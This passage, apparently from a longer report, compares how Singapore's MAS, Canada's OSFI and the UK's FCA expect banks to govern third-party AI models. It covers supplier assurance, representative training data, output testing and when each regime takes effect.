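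A bank remains accountable for AI that another company built. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*, the bank should obtain adequate assurance from the supplier, assess whether the AI suits its intended use, and add other controls where the assurance falls short. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that the bank should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service if the bank can't reduce the risk to a level it accepts.

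These expectations suit a test set built for one use. Banks must also keep an inventory of approved uses and the training data involved, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. Basic policies are enough for low-impact uses such as proofreading emails, while credit decisions need stricter controls. The lender's assistant probably falls between these, since a bad reply could do real harm to someone struggling to pay.

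MAS has also supported more detailed advice. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes a March 2026 toolkit with case studies from financial institutions, and a separate handbook from Singapore's bank association on guardrails for generative AI.

Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), keeps the language of the traditional check in its *Guideline E-23*, which says that the data used to develop a model should be representative, meaning "reflecting the intended target population of the model". OSFI also expects development data to be consistent with live data, and institutions to monitor changes in usage, inputs and software versions.

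During the consultation, firms told OSFI that they would struggle to validate suppliers' products built on large external data sets. OSFI made no exception for these products. It replied that a firm should have controls to assess whether the product "is producing an appropriate response". It also said that its principles do not vary with the type of algorithm. The requirement for representative data therefore still formally applies to a language model, although a bank can't meet it for a corpus it can't inspect. The bank can test the model's outputs, and OSFI's reply points towards that approach.

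| | Singapore | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | October 2027 for oversight and risk assessment; October 2028 for testing and other controls | 1 May 2027 |
| Training data | Record the data involved in an inventory | Should reflect the target population |
| Outside suppliers | Obtain assurance and check suitability for the intended use | Validate and monitor according to risk |
| Uses with little impact | Basic policies may be enough | Fewer requirements for lower-risk models |

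Firms also asked OSFI how closely development data must match live data. OSFI declined to set a threshold and said the answer should depend on the model's risk rating. A Canadian lender would therefore have to decide whether a pass rate of 83.1% was good enough for the assistant, and justify that decision to its own reviewers.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has taken another approach in *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision of firms and from programmes such as AI Live Testing. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful.
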